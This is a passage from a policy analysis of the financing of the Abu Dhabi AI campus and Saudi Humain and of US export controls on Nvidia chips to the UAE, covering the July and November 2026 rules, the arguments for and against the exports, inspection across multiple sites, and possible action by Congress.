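
Private companies have promised roughly $17 billion, about 7% of the approximately $260 billion that the full Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's target for 2030 would together cost at Epoch AI's prices. The $17 billion includes Microsoft's $10 billion, $5.3 billion for Amazon's Saudi region and about $1.9 billion for Amazon's 50 MW. Much of it is for ordinary cloud services that were never part of either project.

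Several commitments would show that private companies were willing to take more of the risk:

- a cloud company buys its own chips for a site in the UAE, without an Emirati promise to replace them
- a tenant signs a long contract for one of the new sites and agrees to keep paying through short outages
- banks lend for a new data center without a state guarantee
- Humain raises most of its $2.5 billion from foreign investors who do not also want Saudi business
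- insurers offer several billion dollars of war cover for one site at a price closer to the prewar level

The tenant's contract would matter most, because lenders and insurers would both want to see it before committing. It would not need to cover a full gigawatt. At the revenue in Carnegie's model, a five-year contract for 100 MW would be worth about $12 billion, more than the $10 billion Microsoft has announced for four Gulf countries by 2030.

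## Will the United States keep allowing the chips?

Besides money and tenants, the campus needs Nvidia chips, which are subject to American export law. The law applies even to chips made in Taiwan, because it covers advanced chips produced anywhere if they have certain links to the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

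The UAE will need American permission to import chips for as long as the campus runs. At TrendForce's ratio of 100,000 chips per 200 MW, 5 GW would hold about 2.5 million chips. If the owners replaced them every five years, they would have to import about 500,000 a year.

### The rules before 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, under a rule summarized in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, extended the restrictions to dozens of other countries in 2023 by using lists it already had. Emirati buyers needed a license for AI chips because the UAE was on one of those lists, Country Group D:4, which exists to control missile technology.

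In 2024 the department created a way to approve trusted foreign data centers in advance, so that each shipment would not need its own license. The data centers had to meet high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. The rule required licenses worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the presidents unveiled the campus, that it would scrap the rule. This helped the UAE less than it seemed to, because the 2023 restrictions still applied.

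### How many chips arrived

The figure most often quoted for the 2025 understanding is up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. G42 had sought 100,000 a year in earlier discussions, according to Just Security. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, which Just Security describes as enough for a 100 MW data center in each country. At TrendForce's ratio, 35,000 chips would fill about 70 MW, so that estimate is roughly right if each company got 35,000 chips but too high if they shared them.

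Even 35,000 chips would fill only about a third of the two buildings Khazna has finished. Before July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch", and nobody has published its size. These figures exclude any chips American companies imported for their own Emirati data centers.

Several disputes slowed the licenses. The Commerce Department reportedly withheld approvals until the UAE acted on its investment pledges, and the State Department hinted at worries about sensitive technology. G42 also reportedly had ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei.

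### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE out of the export-control group for missile technology concerns and into Country Group A:5, alongside long-standing NATO allies. It kept the license requirement for advanced AI chips but exempted certain recipients (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for AI chips? | When the approval ends |
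|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No date set |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No date set |
| MGX | Yes, but officials intend to review applications favorably | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including Khazna and Centix | Yes, unless they win approval | Not applicable |

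The exemption applies only if the company that finally receives the chips and every end user are on the list. The rule doesn't limit how many chips they can import. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that the UAE's license requirements remain and that the US government approves recipients by name, although many reports said the UAE no longer needed licenses. This makes little difference to the campus at present, because G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the list of approved recipients.

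The risk of losing access to the chips could become large in April 2027. According to the rule's introduction, G42 and Core42 must apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April. Under a stricter note in the legal text, their approval expires that day unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. The rule does not define a U.S. company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, but talks on selling a majority stake were still preliminary when Hancock reported on them.

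An expired approval would probably not affect chips already installed, but most of the first gigawatt's chips are due after April. G42 could apply for a new approval. Alternatively, Oracle or OpenAI could take delivery, but that would need new contracts because G42 is paying for the first gigawatt.

The ownership condition would give Washington more control over G42, but it would also make the company more American, and Iran has treated American ownership as a reason to attack.

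### Security, reporting and Chinese customers

The November 2025 licenses came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the July rule attaches no comparable requirements to the chips. The Commerce Department still keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and the Emirati ambassador has described audits and checks by both governments. Neither government appears to have published the audit rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the earlier protection remains.

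The limits on China are clearer. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that companies headquartered in China, or with a parent company there, need a license for advanced chips wherever they operate. Being on the list does not allow G42 to pass chips to such a company.

Renting chips over the internet was harder to control. Just Security's analysts warned that the July rule had removed limits on Chinese remote access, because those limits were conditions of licenses that G42 no longer needed. They were right at the time, but a new rule has since closed much of the gap.

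That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a license for chips going to any data center worldwide that is known to supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in China. It is part of the end-use controls that the July exemption does not override, so it should apply to G42 too.

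The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each number:

1. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion calculations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000.
2. Twelve million divided by 16,000 is 750 H100s.
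3. Each new chip at the campus is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so the threshold is about 300 chips, or four racks.

This is about 0.3% of the capacity of the first 200 MW. A Chinese company could rent that much to run a service but could not use it to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

The rule depends on operators finding out who their customers are. A Chinese company could hide behind a firm in a third country, so the department also requires checks on indirect ownership. If a government tolerates evasion, the department may downgrade that country's export status, so the UAE could lose what it gained in July.

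### The argument for exporting

The Commerce Department justified the July rule mainly by citing the two countries' military partnership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) points to Emirati support in the war with Iran and a commitment to prevent the misuse of American technology. It also says the UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

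The exports also bring American companies revenue (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 is one of the rule's main beneficiaries.

The broader argument is that a country that builds on American chips will stay tied to the United States. The need to replace those chips supports this argument. If the UAE broke its promises, Washington could stop the next delivery, and the campus would slowly fall behind. This gives the United States influence for years after the first sale, but only if future administrations are willing to use it.

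Supporters also warn that the Gulf would otherwise turn to China. That threat was weak in 2025, when China could not make enough advanced chips for itself. It will grow if Chinese production catches up.

### The argument against

Just Security's analysis makes the fullest case against the July rule. Two of its three authors, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, argued in 2025 against putting America's largest data centers in the Gulf. They and Leber now object that the United States gave up control over a strategic resource and got little in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties to China or Russia.

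They have three main fears:

- **Chinese access.** The November rule answers part of this objection, but its success depends on enforcement.
- **Theft of models.** A thief can copy a trained model's parameters without taking any hardware. The Biden-era rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' parameters, but the November rule removed that category.
- **Loss in war.** The July rule encourages companies to put critical computers within easy range of Iranian drones and missiles.

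The third fear, that a missile attack could destroy the chips, has grown most since the campus was announced. Export controls can keep chips out of China but don't reduce this risk. Losing one 100 MW building would mean losing about 50,000 scarce chips. The damage to American AI would depend on how much of its computing was in the UAE, so this is a better argument against 5 GW than against 200 MW.

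Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify about the rule and its risks to national security, ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported. MGX had invested $2 billion using a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family. Sheikh Tahnoun had also paid about $500 million for part of a cryptocurrency company started by relatives of Trump and of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, according to Just Security.

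The timing does not prove that the administration allowed the chips because of the payments, since it also had military and commercial reasons to help the UAE. But the timing makes the policy easier for a later government to attack, even one that accepts the security argument.

### Do the approvals cover new sites?

The July rule approves companies rather than specific sites. Its list of American companies gives no addresses, and the address column for G42 and Core42 is marked "reserved". A note allows approved recipients to take delivery at any of their addresses in the UAE, but it refers to a separate exemption for military and other sensitive goods, an exemption G42 and Core42 do not have. It is still fairly safe to infer that G42 can send chips to a new site without seeking approval again.

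The owner of a new site could matter more than its location. Centix, which plans the underground campus at Al Ain, is not on the list and would need approval to import its own chips. Microsoft or another listed company could presumably install chips there for its own use.

Splitting the campus would not help an operator avoid the November limit on sales to Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to "linked data centers" as a group if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A network that trains models across several sites would probably count as linked. An operator could sell Chinese companies almost 750 H100s' worth of computing from each of ten separate sites, but only that much in total from ten linked sites.

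### Inspecting many sites

Neither government appears to have published a plan for inspecting a network, so the effect of splitting the campus has to be inferred.

An auditor counting the chips would need to check the same number of racks whether they were at one site or spread across forty. The full 5 GW would have about 35,000 racks. If 1% of them were missing, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of noticing. With forty sites, however, the auditor would have to travel to all of them to check seven or eight racks at each. An auditor who visited only ten of them would have a 75% chance of missing a theft confined to one site.

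Each site would also need its own guards and delivery checks. If ten sites held copies of a valuable model, a thief could try to steal it from any of them.

An underground site is harder to watch from outside because satellites cannot see the halls, but it may be easier to guard because everything has to pass through a few tunnel entrances. Access for American inspectors matters most. Reuters' sources said the mountain sites might hold the military's data. The sites that are hardest to inspect could therefore belong to the Emirati armed forces, which can import chips without a license under an approval that has no end date.

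Inspectors looking for Chinese customers would learn more from contracts, payments and network records than from counting racks. These records could be in one place if one company ran all the sites, but inspectors would need separate sets from five operators.

Technology could help verify where the chips are. A server at a known location can send a chip a message and time the reply, which sets a maximum distance between them. At the speed of light in fiber, an error of one millisecond in the round-trip time changes the distance estimate by about 100 kilometers. That is accurate enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from Shanghai, but not two nearby sites in the UAE.

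### What Congress could change

The outgoing Congress was already tightening the rules in December. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The UAE is unlikely to count as a country of concern while it has the same export status as NATO allies. Another of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are, at least as first introduced.

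Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. They could write conditions on the UAE's chips into law, for example by limiting the number of chips, requiring inspections or removing G42 from the list. President Trump could veto such a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. The defense bill for the following year would be a likely place for new conditions, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Trump vetoed that year's bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

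With a majority, Democrats can hold hearings without the president's approval, call Lutnick to testify, and demand the terms of the earlier licenses. Hearings alone would not stop a shipment, but officials might approve fewer exceptions if they expected to defend each one in public.

A president can act faster than Congress. The Commerce Department put the July rule into effect without first asking for public comments, and a later administration could reverse it the same way. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about a year after Epoch AI's median date for the first gigawatt and probably before most of the other four gigawatts are finished.

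The first test is G42's deadline on 6 April. If American investors buy a majority of the company and the department renews its approval without an end date, the supply of chips should be fairly safe until 2029. A short extension would leave G42 dependent on the next decision. After that, the best evidence would be a published count of the chips delivered and an inspection agreement that covers every site, including those underground. A tenant considering a ten-year contract would still face a risk, because no American law guarantees the UAE its chips.
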